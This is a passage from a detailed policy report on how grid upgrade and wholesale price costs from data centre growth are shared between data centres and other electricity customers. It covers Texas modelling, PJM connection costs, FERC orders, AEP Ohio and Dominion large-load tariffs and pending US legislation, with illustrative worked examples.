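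Any estimate therefore needs a rule for attributing the cost. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, the Texas simulation by Zhou, Xia and colleagues, attributes an upgrade to data centres only if the line or transformer was within its limit before they arrived and reached it afterwards. An upgrade counts in full if data centres push the equipment from 99% to 101% of its limit, but not at all if it was already at 101%. In one test of the simulated grid without data centres, 73 lines and transformers would exceed their limits if another piece of equipment failed. Fixing all the existing problems as well raises the estimated cost from $32.4 billion to $35.6 billion.

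If a utility would have rebuilt a $100 million line in ten years anyway, a data centre that needs it now has only brought the expense forward. At the 7.42% return in the earlier substation example, doing the work ten years early costs about $51 million in today's money, ignoring later replacements. If the utility charged the data centre the full $100 million, its other customers would get a new line at the data centre's expense. If it charged the data centre nothing, those customers would pay the extra cost of building early.

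Neuman (2026), in *AI data centers*, reports for NPR that it is hard to determine how much households benefit from such upgrades and how much they pay for them. Regulators settle the question after hearing competing proposals. An article from the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business points out that large data centres can afford to hire cost-allocation experts to write their proposals.

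### Sharing costs by use at the peak

Grid operators commonly divide the cost of shared lines by how much power each buyer's customers use when demand is highest. Texas uses the highest peak in each of four months, June to September:

share of cost = customer's average use at the four peaks / everyone's average use at the four peaks

Suppose a region's existing lines cost $900 million a year and its customers draw 9,000 MW at the peaks, so they pay $100,000 per megawatt. A new data centre adds 1,000 MW. The table shows the results under different rules and amounts of reinforcement.

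| Case | Yearly cost of reinforcement | Data centre pays | Others pay | Change for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | – | – | $900m | – |
| Everyone shares all costs | $150m | $105m | $945m | +$45m |
| Same, but data centre cuts its peak use by 80% | $150m | $23m | $1,027m | +$127m |
| Same, but shares follow last year's peaks | $150m | $0 | $1,050m | +$150m |
| Everyone shares all costs, cheaper reinforcement | $50m | $95m | $855m | −$45m |
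| Data centre pays for reinforcement only | $150m | $150m | $900m | 0 |
| Data centre pays for reinforcement and its share of old lines | $150m | $240m | $810m | −$90m |

When all customers share all costs, other customers' transmission charges stay the same if the data centre's upgrades cost $100 million a year, which is the same cost per megawatt as the existing grid. If the upgrades cost less, those charges fall, even though other customers help pay for the upgrades.

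A data centre can avoid much of its share of grid costs by switching to its own generators, or pausing some of its computing, for a few peak hours a year. If the utility has already built lines for the full 1,000 MW, this doesn't reduce the cost of those lines. An 80% cut in the data centre's peak use then moves another $82 million a year to other customers, or about 0.19 cents per kWh if those customers have a 55% load factor.

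The same cut can save money if the data centre commits to it before the utility builds. Suppose a binding promise reduces the cost of reinforcement from $150 million to $30 million a year. Other customers would pay only about $10 million more than they did without the data centre. A charge that rewards low use at the peak is reasonable when planners can rely on the reduction, but it shifts costs to other customers when they can't. A 2025 Texas law requires a review of the four-peak method.

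Rules that use past peaks also create a delay, because a new data centre has no record of use. Other customers pay for its lines until the next calculation, and they keep paying if the data centre never opens.

### The count of connection costs in PJM

Utilities usually charge a customer with unusual needs for its own connection, according to a brief by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, quoted by Energy Central. Data centres of 100 MW or more are a newer kind of customer because they need their own high-voltage equipment. In PJM, utilities have mostly put the cost of that equipment into general transmission rates.

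The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) reports that Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the group, found 130 projects connecting data centres directly to the transmission system in utilities' 2024 filings in seven PJM states. The projects cost $4.3 billion in total, including $1.9 billion in Virginia, $1.3 billion in Ohio and $492 million in Pennsylvania. Utilities passed on the full cost of over 95% of the projects through customers' bills. Data Center Frontier's *Study Finds $4B in Data Center Grid Costs Shifted to Consumers* suggests that only six were exceptions.

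Jacobs (2025), in *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*, blames an outdated practice that was not designed for customers as large as cities. Energy Central's *Do data centers shift costs to normal utility customers?* reports that the brief also describes a gap between regulators. Upgrade costs enter federally regulated rates, where they are mixed with ordinary spending on reliability and ageing equipment, and hardly anyone reviews them individually. Utilities have little reason to object, since they earn a return on equipment they finance themselves but not on equipment customers pay for directly.

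The $4.3 billion is the value of projects approved in one year, not what customers paid that year. Under the financing terms in the substation example, customers would owe about $430 million in the first full year and nearly $11 billion over 40 years, before income tax. Households would pay only part of this, because businesses and data centres also pay transmission rates.

A data centre's ordinary transmission charges could exceed the cost of its connection. The average connection project cost about $33 million, or roughly $3.3 million in the first year, while a 100 MW data centre would pay $10 million a year at the invented region's rate of about $100,000 per megawatt. But some sites need more than one project, and the count leaves out reinforcement elsewhere on the network. The ordinary charges are also supposed to help pay for the existing grid. Jacobs has good evidence that utilities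 spread the cost of connections built for single customers, but his figures don't show how much this raises other customers' total bills.

According to *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), by the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, utilities ask state regulators to keep their contracts with data centres confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to detect when other customers are covering part of the cost of an individual site.

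### The Cornell estimate

Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University attempted a broader count, published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026. They combined data on about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres with infrastructure projects on four major US grids from 2020 to 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), a news report that draws on the university's announcement, grid costs linked to data centres' growth came to $8.25 billion in 2025. Data centres paid $3.12 billion of this, or 38%, and the other $5.13 billion fell largely on residents.

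Feng's co-author, You, told the university that the way costs are shared is part of the problem. Many allocations are based on past consumption, and a data centre that hasn't been built yet has none. This is the delay shown in the table above, and it matters most when data centres are growing quickly. Feng and You also found that residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help to pay for upgrades linked to data centres in Virginia. Jacobs's count covers local projects, so it would miss much of this effect.

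The 38% could be too high or too low, depending on which projects Feng and You linked to data centres and how much of each they counted. Bot Mutiny does not explain their method. If they counted the full cost of every line that data centres helped to fill, the $8.25 billion includes upgrades that other customers also needed. If they counted only projects that utilities attributed to data centres, the total probably leaves out some grid reinforcement.

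It is also unclear whether the $8.25 billion is a yearly charge or the value of new projects. The announcement compares it with transmission investment on the four grids, which rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34 billion in 2025. Utilities' total transmission spending did not grow seventeenfold in those years, so these figures probably cover only some projects, perhaps those approved or completed in each year. If the $5.13 billion is also investment rather than a yearly charge, other customers will repay it over decades, starting at about $500 million a year on the terms used above.

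Feng and You's result may be consistent with Jacobs's finding that utilities passed on nearly all connection costs. When a utility puts a project into general rates, Jacobs counts the whole cost as passed on, even though data centres pay part of those rates. Feng and You estimate how much data centres paid in the end.

The heavier burden that CBS News reported for poorer rural households could have at least two causes. Households that heat with electricity use more of it, so they pay more when a utility adds a fixed amount to each kilowatt-hour. The same dollar increase also takes a larger share of a smaller income. An extra $100 a year is 0.33% of $30,000 but 0.1% of $100,000. Allocation rules that treat all households alike can therefore burden poorer ones more.

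Feng and You also estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 17% around Dallas and 15% in Virginia, with no clear change in New York. The Virginia estimate matches the Dallas Fed's revised simulation. An earlier version of that simulation showed little effect in most of California, but results for a wide region can obscure a large increase in a small area where the transmission lines into it are full.

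### Why wholesale prices outweigh line costs in the Texas model

For the Texas simulation, Zhou and colleagues calculated transmission and wholesale costs separately. They placed the 38.9 GW of announced projects at 51 points on a model of the grid, then found the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and lines that could serve them from May to October. They used a second, more detailed model to check which lines and transformers would exceed their limits if any single piece of equipment failed.

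In the 2023 weather case, the average wholesale price rises from $26.43 to $37.67 per MWh, which adds 1.12 cents per kWh to household costs. The reinforcement costs $32.4 billion to build, or $2.72 billion a year at 8% interest over 40 years. This adds another 0.52 cents, for a total of 1.64 cents per kWh.

The 0.52 cents per kWh comes from the four-peak formula. With the data centres, the four peaks average about 119 GW, so the reinforcement costs roughly $22.80 a year for each kilowatt of peak use. The representative household draws twice its average power at those peaks. If it averages 1 kW over the year, it uses 8,760 kWh, draws 2 kW at the peaks and owes about $46 a year.

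Under this rule, data centres pay $0.82 billion of the $2.72 billion because they make up 30% of peak demand. Other customers pay the remaining 70%, although the model attributes all of these upgrades to data centres. If data centres are left out of the calculation, the full $2.72 billion falls on the remaining 83 GW of peak demand. The charge then rises to 0.75 cents, and the total increase rises to 1.87 cents. The result would be the same if data centres stopped drawing power from the grid during all four peaks after the lines had been built.

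At the other extreme, data centres could pay the entire $2.72 billion. Households would then avoid the 0.52 cents but still pay the 1.12 cents from higher wholesale prices. Strict rules on transmission costs would therefore prevent less than a third of the increase in this case.

Building gas plants near the data centres has a larger effect. In the main case, developers can add gas capacity only where gas plants already exist. About 35% of the new demand is at points without them, so lines have to bring in its power. When Zhou and colleagues allow gas plants at all 51 points, the model adds them at 44. The wholesale increase falls from 1.12 to 0.46 cents, while the transmission charge falls only from 0.52 to 0.45 cents. Together they come to 0.92 cents.

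Most of the transmission charge remains because the grid needs spare paths in case equipment fails, even with plants nearby. Reinforcement would still cost an estimated $28.3 billion. The saving on wholesale prices also depends on cheap gas plants. If those near the data centres cost 50% more than usual, the modelled grid includes almost as many new lines as before. Turbines are in short supply, so the 0.92-cent result may be optimistic.

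Construction costs also depend on the site. Adding 5 GW of demand near Austin requires $137 million a year in new plants, batteries and lines, compared with $252 million at Childress in north-west Texas. But the average wholesale price across the state rises by about the same amount wherever the demand is, by $4.10 to $4.60 per MWh, so a well-chosen site does little to protect households from higher market prices.

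The exact totals are less reliable than these comparisons. When Zhou and colleagues use weather from other years, the 1.64-cent figure ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. They also exclude the part of any price above Texas's $5,000 per MWh limit. Including it would raise the 2023 wholesale increase from 1.12 cents to about 2.4 to 2.7 cents. If developers built only a quarter of the announced capacity, the increase would still be 0.67 cents, so cancelled projects would reduce it less than proportionally. The engineering model uses a synthetic grid, and reinforcing that grid costs about 20 times as much per year as the new lines in the planning model.

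### What other customers gain

The Texas calculation also adds other customers' share of the new lines without subtracting what data centres would pay towards the existing ones. Suppose the existing lines cost $5 billion a year. Data centres that made up 30% of peak demand would take over about $1.5 billion. Other customers' transmission costs would then rise by about $0.4 billion a year instead of $1.9 billion, and the 0.52-cent increase would shrink to about 0.11 cents. If the existing lines cost more than about $6.3 billion a year, other customers' transmission charges would fall.

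This is the strongest objection to treating a share of upgrade costs as a loss to households. It applies only if data centres use as much power at peak times as planners expected, and it does not cover wholesale prices.

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026), the MIT study that found a 2.7% rise in average retail rates, also found that utilities invested more and regulators approved larger rate bases when data centres arrived. Prices rose less where the grid came to be used more fully, but on average the extra sales did not offset the increase.

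New lines can also bring cheaper power to other customers. With 2022 and 2023 weather, the expanded Texas grid in the model is less congested than the original grid without data centres. Serving the data centres with new plants and batteries alone would cost $16.7 billion a year in investment, compared with $4.5 billion when developers can also add lines. For a modelled retailer with steady demand, the lines save $7.35 per MWh on wholesale power and add $2.60 to $3.30 in transmission charges. This is a good reason to build the lines if the data centres are coming anyway. But wholesale prices still rise overall, so customers are not necessarily better off than they would be without data centres.

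### Federal rules on connecting large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission rates across most of the country, has not yet settled who should pay for network upgrades. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, directed it to write a national rule for new loads of 20 MW or more. He proposed, among other principles, that the large load should pay 100% of the cost of network upgrades, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

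On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their existing terms for large loads or propose changes. The Texas operator is not one of the six. The law firm Bracewell (2026) notes that FERC took no action outside the regional operators' territories, although Wright's proposal had raised that possibility.

Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) sets out the terms of the order to PJM, which deals with several of the problems described above. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new site of at least 50 MW that connects at more than 69 kilovolts. PJM would have to publish searchable data on the upgrades such sites need and the estimated cost of those upgrades, which would make counts like Jacobs's much easier. Applicants would pay a non-refundable fee and disclose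 similar requests for the same project, which should discourage speculative applications.

Each large customer would also sign a cost recovery agreement and provide financial security. FERC's preliminary view is that the minimum payment should depend on how many megawatts the customer requests. In the invented region, a data centre that reserved 1,000 MW would still have to pay for 1,000 MW if it opened late or used only half of that. Customers willing to limit their use could instead choose a more flexible service, which might let the utility build less for them.

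A data centre can guarantee its payments and still leave other customers paying for part of an expensive upgrade. If the data centre in the table guaranteed the ordinary charge of $105 million, other customers would still pay $45 million more than before. FERC wants the agreements to make large customers responsible for all the costs of serving them, so the result will depend on how the final terms calculate those costs. Consumer advocates from five states argued that the PJM order fails to address how to allocate the costs of network upgrades (Howland, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026). FERC commissioner Judy Chang warned that individually negotiated agreements may not be enough to prevent unfair cost shifts (Orrick, *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies*, 2026).

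FERC's authority also has limits. In October it rejected most of a separate PJM plan to cut power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16, 2026. PJM wants to study new generators and large loads together and finish in one year instead of two. It would also ask for financial commitments earlier and offer large customers new kinds of transmission service, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Other operators focused on flexible loads, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection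 reforms at FERC* (2026). FERC can still reject the proposals or require changes.

Even strict federal terms would only partly determine what households pay for a new line. FERC says its orders guard against cost shifts among transmission customers, which are mainly utilities and other suppliers. It leaves the states to prevent cost shifts among those companies' retail customers. If FERC assigned the full cost of an upgrade to the utility that serves a data centre, the state commission would still decide how much of it the utility could collect from households.

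## Tariffs written for large customers: what they require and whether they protect others

Before a utility builds anything, a state commission can require a data centre to commit to paying for the capacity it reserves. These commitments are usually part of a large-load tariff, which sets terms for customers above a certain size. By the end of March 2026, 60 US utilities had adopted or proposed 77 of these tariffs and related service rules, 51 of which had been approved, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*. The energy information company Halcyon had found 264 by mid-August, but it counts individual filings and includes those for factories.

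These tariffs can protect other customers well if a data centre opens late, uses less power than it reserved or leaves early, as long as it can pay what it owes. They do not stop the data centre from raising regional market prices.

### The terms and the risk each one covers

Researchers at Berkeley Lab and Brattle compared 55 of the tariffs in Halcyon's collection, according to Utility Dive's *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (2026). All the tariffs they examined in 2026 set a minimum size, which ranged from less than 1 MW to 150 MW. More than two-thirds also required a minimum bill, a minimum contract length and collateral.

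Some utilities put data centres in a separate rate class. If a data centre shares a class with factories, the factories may pay part of any cost it adds to that class. A separate class lets the commission work out the cost of serving data centres and set their rates accordingly. The parties can still argue over whether to divide the cost of shared equipment by peak demand or by energy use.

A minimum bill covers the risk that a data centre uses less power than it reserved. The 500 MW data centre in the earlier example pays 8 cents per kWh, or $280 million a year. If 3.5 cents of that is for energy, the rest is $158 million a year in demand charges. That is about $30 million more than the $127 million annual cost of the equipment the utility built for the data centre. If the data centre's energy use and peak both halve, the demand charges fall to $79 million, well below that cost. A minimum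 of 85% of the original demand charges would keep them at $134 million, enough to cover the equipment.

| Case | Data centre pays | Others' rate (cents/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| No data centre | – | 14.0 |
| Expected use | $280m | 13.7 |
| Half the expected use, no minimum | $140m | 14.5 |
| Half the expected use, 60% minimum | $156m | 14.3 |
| Half the expected use, 85% minimum | $195m | 13.9 |
| Never opens, no minimum | $0 | 15.3 |
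| Never opens, 85% minimum | $134m | 13.9 |
| Expensive to serve, half the expected use, 85% minimum | $195m | 15.5 |

The break-even minimum here is about 81%, but it would differ for another utility because it depends on how far the demand charges exceed the cost of the equipment. In the last row, the equipment costs $280 million a year, and the demand charges would not cover it even with a 100% minimum. Some tariffs therefore add a "hold harmless" clause, which requires the customer to pay any shortfall between its payments and the actual cost of serving it.

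The contract length determines how long the minimum bill lasts. Tariffs that utilities proposed before 2025 required contracts of five years on average, and later ones required 12. Entergy Louisiana has a tariff with a five-year minimum, while El Paso Electric has proposed 20 years. Even 12 years is short compared with the life of the equipment. If customers pay off a $100 million substation evenly over 40 years, $70 million is still outstanding after 12. To recover the rest, the utility needs the data centre to stay or another customer to replace it.

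A ramp period gives the data centre a timetable for reaching its full reserved capacity. This limits how long a slow start can last, but leaves some of the risk with other customers. If the data centre in the example has to reserve only half its capacity in the first year, the utility collects $67 million under an 85% minimum. If the utility has already built everything needed for full capacity, other customers could have to cover the remaining $60 million that year, or 0.6 cents per kWh.

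Collateral covers the risk that the customer can't pay. A developer may set up a separate company for each project, with few assets besides the data centre. An exit fee charges the customer for ending the contract early, so the customer can't leave without paying just as the utility finishes building.

If a data centre pays for equipment before the utility builds it, the cost need not enter other customers' rates. According to an expert interviewed in *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026), upfront payment works better for a data centre's own connection than for regional upgrades, whose costs are harder to assign. More utilities are also charging upfront for the studies they carry out before connecting a customer.

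### How AEP Ohio's tariff works

Ohio has a restructured market, so AEP Ohio's tariff secures payment for lines and substations, not power plants.

In 2023 central Ohio accounted for about 4,000 MW of AEP Ohio's peak demand of roughly 9,400 MW. Kamran Ali, an AEP official, testified that the company had signed agreements to connect another 4,000 MW of data centres there by 2030, and that developers had proposed a further 30,000 MW, according to News From The States. AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in March 2023 while it studied the effect on its lines. In May 2024 it asked to set special terms for them. Latitude Media reported that it first wanted a minimum bill of 90%.

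The case produced two rival settlements. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, the Data Center Coalition and a manufacturers' group signed the first in October 2024. Two weeks later, AEP Ohio, the regulator's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart signed the second. The regulator, PUCO (2025), adopted the second in July 2025 and told AEP Ohio to start connecting data centres again. A lawyer for the consumer advocate told WYSU (2025) that it can be uncertain when a data centre will start using all the power in its contract.

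The table compares the terms in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* with those of GS-5, a new Dominion rate class in Virginia. The GS-5 terms come mainly from Compute Law Blog, which cites the Virginia regulator's order, and from *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion GS-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 25 MW or more | 25 MW or more |
| Minimum bill | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | 85% for transmission and distribution, 60% for generation |
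| Contract length | Ramp of up to 4 years, plus 8 years | 14 years |
| Ramp | At least 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of capacity in years one to four | Up to 4 years, adding at least 20% of capacity each year |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges over the contract, unless the customer has strong credit and ample cash | Required; the amount depends on credit rating |
| Leaving early | Three years' minimum charges, no sooner than five years after the ramp | Minimum charges for the 14-year contract, payable upfront |
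| Reserving less | Up to 25%, if another data centre takes over the capacity | With three years' notice, up to 20%, or 50% with a replacement customer |

Before the tariff, AEP Ohio's minimum was 65%, according to *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, a summary of the order by the law firm Vorys. The new 85% minimum applies in full only to large sites. The formula sets the minimum at 60% for a site of just over 25 MW and 77% for one of 75 MW, and it reaches 85% at about 117 MW. Customers pay on 85% of their highest demand in the previous 11 months if that is more than the minimum. AEP Ohio adds together new sites under common ownership when it calculates the minimum, so a company can't lower it by dividing a campus into smaller projects.

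The option to leave early is more limited than it seems. A customer with a four-year ramp can leave after year nine at the earliest, and must then pay an exit fee equal to three more years of minimum charges. The customer therefore pays 12 years of minimum charges, the same as if it had stayed for the full contract.

If the 500 MW data centre in the example signed on these terms, its minimum charges over 12 years would total about $1.45 billion. A company without strong credit would have to provide collateral of about $730 million. If the company went bankrupt before the data centre opened, the collateral would pay for the equipment for nearly six years. After that, other customers would have to cover the cost unless the utility found a new user.

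AEP Ohio also protects itself during construction. If a customer cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months, the customer must reimburse the full cost of the work. This obligation ends when AEP Ohio finishes building, and the minimum bill then applies.

### What happened to the queue

When AEP Ohio asked developers to pay for an engineering study, projects totalling about 13,000 MW went ahead, less than half of the original 30,000 MW. After seeing the costs, developers signed contracts for only 5,642 MW, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*. AEP Ohio said the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, as intended.

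The Ohio Manufacturers' Association replied that the 30,000 MW had never been a planning forecast, and that AEP had not changed what it told PJM to expect. Both accounts may be right. The signed contracts are good evidence that most of the inquiries were not firm. But dropping a project from a list saves other customers money only if AEP would otherwise have built lines for it or PJM would have counted it when setting capacity requirements.

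AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 MW of data centres before the regulator approved the tariff. These customers are exempt for now, though AEP Ohio says a pending rate case could change that. They account for about two-thirds of the nearly 18,000 MW under contract. For comparison, AEP Ohio's total peak demand in recent years has been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW.

### The objections in Ohio

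The manufacturers have appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that AEP has singled out one industry without proper evidence and could do the same to others. *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2025) also cites testimony from the association's expert that the tariff could create "several billion dollars in new costs to customers".

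The concern about discrimination has some support elsewhere. Of the 18 terms in the Berkeley Lab and Brattle survey, only the rule limiting a tariff to particular types of customer is becoming less common. A size threshold achieves much the same result, since a 300 MW factory that closes early leaves a substation unused just as a 300 MW data centre would.

*Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (Prabhakar, 2026), published by the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, argues that the tariff will drive data centres away and leave households to pay for a grid that AEP keeps expanding regardless. It relies on Ramsey pricing, the principle that a utility distorts customers' choices least if it recovers fixed costs mainly from those who will not change their behaviour when prices rise. Households can't easily move to avoid a small increase, but data centres can choose another state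 or generate their own power. However, Indiana Michigan Power, another AEP utility, has an 80% minimum, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed that settlement.

A minimum bill can raise the price per kWh. If the data centre in the example used half the electricity it expected to, it would pay 11.2 cents per kWh with an 85% minimum, instead of 8 cents without one. But it can avoid most of the increase by reserving only the capacity it needs, which the tariff is partly designed to encourage. The difference between Ohio's 85% minimum and Indiana's 80% is also small, and the lower minimum would save the data centre at most about $8 million a year.

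The argument also depends on how sensitive data centres are to price. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) describes them as "relatively price-insensitive". If that is right, Ramsey pricing would put more of the fixed costs on data centres, not less. Ramsey pricing also aims for efficiency rather than fairness, so a commission may reasonably refuse to charge households more just because they can't leave.

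Prabhakar's warning that AEP will build anyway is harder to dismiss, because the parent company has a $72 billion capital plan. If a customer cancels, the reimbursement rule covers work done for that customer, but it does not cover lines that AEP builds in the hope of future customers. Still, the tariff has not driven everyone away so far, as customers have signed up for 5,642 MW, more than half of the utility's recent peak demand.

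### Do large customers cover their costs?

In 2024 Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), studied data centres in Virginia, which has more of them than any other state. JLARC, which has no stake in the industry, found that rates at the time divided costs appropriately, so data centres were paying for the service they received. It also warned that their growth would probably raise costs for everyone. By 2040 a typical Dominion household could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month for generation and transmission, before inflation. Both findings can be true because household rates can rise even if data centres don't shift their costs onto other customers.

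The consultancy E3 did the modelling for JLARC and has since written several papers for companies in the industry. Amazon commissioned E3 (2025), the case studies of its own data centres mentioned earlier. They cover Dominion, Pacific Gas & Electric in California, Entergy Mississippi and a cooperative in Oregon. Because the studies include only four utilities and one owner, they don't show what a typical data centre pays.

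Bertolacini and colleagues, also at E3, tested GS-5. CloudHQ, a data centre developer, paid for their study and reviewed it before publication. They modelled a hypothetical 100 MW data centre in Virginia and assumed that the grid had no spare capacity, so the utility had to build capacity to serve it. In their main case, the data centre got 60% of its power from the PJM market and the rest in equal parts from solar, wind, gas and batteries.

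Over the lifetime of the assets, the data centre paid $836 million and cost $799 million to serve, in 2025 dollars. That leaves $37 million for other customers, or about 27 cents a year for a household using 10,000 kWh. With cheaper generation the surplus rose to $166 million, and with more expensive generation it became a loss of $92 million. In the main case, costs 5% higher than expected would wipe out the surplus. Bertolacini and colleagues leave out the recent swings in PJM's capacity prices, which is a serious omission because the data centre buys most of its power from that market.

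Their results are more useful for judging what happens if a data centre never opens. Under Dominion's previous terms, the 100 MW site would leave a net cost of $415 million. Under GS-5, the exit fee and collateral reduce that to $57 million, or 86% less. The remaining cost is about 42 cents a year for the same household. If 5,000 MW of data centres never opened, it would be about $21 a year.

That calculation counts the exit fee as paid in full, but a bankrupt company might not pay it, and the collateral is much smaller than 14 years of charges. A company with a good credit rating must provide collateral covering most of the first year's expected revenue, and one with a lower rating must provide more than a year's worth. A downturn in the AI industry could bankrupt several developers at once, when replacements would be hardest to find. On the other hand, the worst case leaves out any income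 the utility could earn by selling the unused generating capacity in the PJM market.

Bertolacini and colleagues also estimate that a data centre's payments would recover the cost of 100 MW of capacity in about 13 years, at least three years sooner than payments from households. GS-5's 14-year contract is just long enough for that, with little room for delays or unexpected costs.

Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings and doubted utilities' claims that they keep data centres' costs separate from other customers' costs. It points to political pressure on regulators to approve projects that elected officials have already promoted. Technology companies have also repeatedly told regulators that they might invest elsewhere if rates are unfavourable. These pressures don't prove that costs were shifted to other customers, but they are a reason not to rely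 on a utility's own cost study.

Few data centres have completed a full contract under the new terms, and none has fully tested the exit provisions of a 12- or 14-year agreement. Beer and colleagues say that how well these protections work over the long term needs more research. E3 (2026) adds that the tariffs differ so much that it is hard to compare what customers pay under them.

### What a minimum bill does not cover

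The biggest gap in these tariffs is that they don't protect other customers from higher wholesale prices. With an 85% minimum bill, the data centre in the example leaves other customers nearly $7 million a year better off when it uses half the power expected. But if its demand raises the wholesale price by as little as 70 cents per MWh, those customers pay enough extra for their own power to cancel the gain. A higher minimum bill would not prevent that price increase.

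AEP Ohio's customers are exposed to this because their suppliers buy capacity through PJM. When a data centre signs a contract, the company adds it to the demand forecast it gives PJM. These firm commitments make the forecast more reliable, but the new demand can still raise the capacity price for everyone. The tariff lowers that price only by keeping speculative projects out of the forecast, which the manufacturers say it has not done.

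Ohio customers can buy electricity from a competing supplier or take the utility's default service, for which AEP Ohio buys power in auctions. If bidders feared that a data centre might return to the default service when market prices rose, they would charge more to cover the risk, and households would pay the increase. PUCO (2026) ordered AEP Ohio in August to require 180 days' notice from a returning data centre. AEP Ohio must then buy power for the data centre separately and charge it the full cost. This protects households from the cost of supplying the data centre, but not from its effect on the regional price.

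Another gap is that AEP Ohio's tariff leaves regional upgrades of shared transmission lines to PJM's planning process, which may spread their cost over customers in several states.

### How a utility can keep the gain between rate cases

Even when a data centre pays more than it costs to serve, other customers' rates don't fall automatically. The commission sets rates from the costs and sales it expects in a chosen year, and those rates usually stay in place until the next rate case. If a data centre opens between rate cases, the utility keeps the surplus. In the example, a three-year delay would be worth $90 million to the utility.

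In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026), of the consultancy Current Energy Group, describes how a utility can keep much more money. Burgess writes that some utilities combine updated costs with older, lower sales figures when they ask for new rates. The rate then includes the cost of equipment for new customers but doesn't account for the money those customers will pay.

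Suppose the utility in the example has a rate case just before the data centre opens. Its original costs are $1,400 million a year, and new equipment has added $127 million a year. If the commission divides the total by the old sales of 10 TWh, the rate is 15.3 cents per kWh. The data centre then opens and pays $280 million a year, of which $123 million covers its energy. The utility now collects $158 million a year more than its costs, which already include its allowed profit. If the commission had counted the data centre's payments, other customers would have paid 13.7 cents per kWh.

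AEP has told investors that this kind of growth is profitable. In a 2025 earnings call quoted by the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, it said that higher peak demand and the minimums in its newer tariffs, mostly in Indiana, were "driving up revenues". Its costs were growing too, so it was not necessarily earning more than regulators allowed. Delays can also hurt a utility, which may have to wait for a rate case to recover the cost of a new line.

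Commissions can avoid the mismatch by using costs and sales from the same period. They can also order the utility to record a new data centre's payments in a separate account and return any surplus to customers. Some states use decoupling, which adjusts rates every year so that the utility collects its approved revenue whatever its sales. This keeps the utility from profiting from higher sales, as long as the adjustment includes sales to data centres.

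### State and federal laws

Some states require protections for other customers by law. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 requires a separate class for data centres above 20 MW and contracts of at least ten years. Other states have moved more cautiously. In the first half of 2025, Utah let customers above 100 MW take their service requests to the state regulator and told the regulator to look into flexible tariffs, while North Dakota ordered a study, according to *Large Load Customer Treatment*.

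The US House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act by 52 votes to 0 on July 21, 2026. The bill would create a federal standard under which data centres pay the full cost of the new generation and transmission they need. But states would only have to consider adopting it, according to E&E News' *House committee approves data center energy bill*. Patel's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (2026) reported that the White House expanded its voluntary pledge for technology companies the same week.

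A June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) says that rates should recover the "full, incremental cost" of any upgrade needed to serve a large customer. In the low-cost case of the example, a data centre that paid exactly its incremental cost would leave other customers at 14.0 cents per kWh, compared with 13.7 cents under the 8-cent rate. The standard would prevent a direct loss on new equipment, but it wouldn't require the data centre to contribute to the existing grid or compensate anyone for higher market prices. Regulators would still have to decide which upgrades the data centre made necessary.

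The bill also calls for upfront financial assurances in case demand changes after the utility has built, according to the Office of Rep. Julie Fedorchak (2026), a committee member. Just before the vote, the committee's leaders limited the bill to data centres. An earlier version could have covered any project with peak demand of at least 100 MW, according to *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026). The article notes that the change could invite lawsuits, and that Google and Microsoft had backed the bill.

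Several Democrats voted for the Ratepayer Protection Act in the House committee but wanted stronger legislation. "We are not doing what this moment demands of us," said Paul Tonko of New York (E&E News, *House committee narrows data center energy bill*). Another House bill, the *Power for the People Act of 2026*, would promote separate rate classes for data centres and separate queues for connecting them. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio has introduced a Senate version of the Ratepayer Protection Act. After the committee vote, the House version still needed full House approval. Even if it becomes law, a state could consider its standard and decide not to adopt it.

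## Individual deals: special contracts, self-supply and company promises

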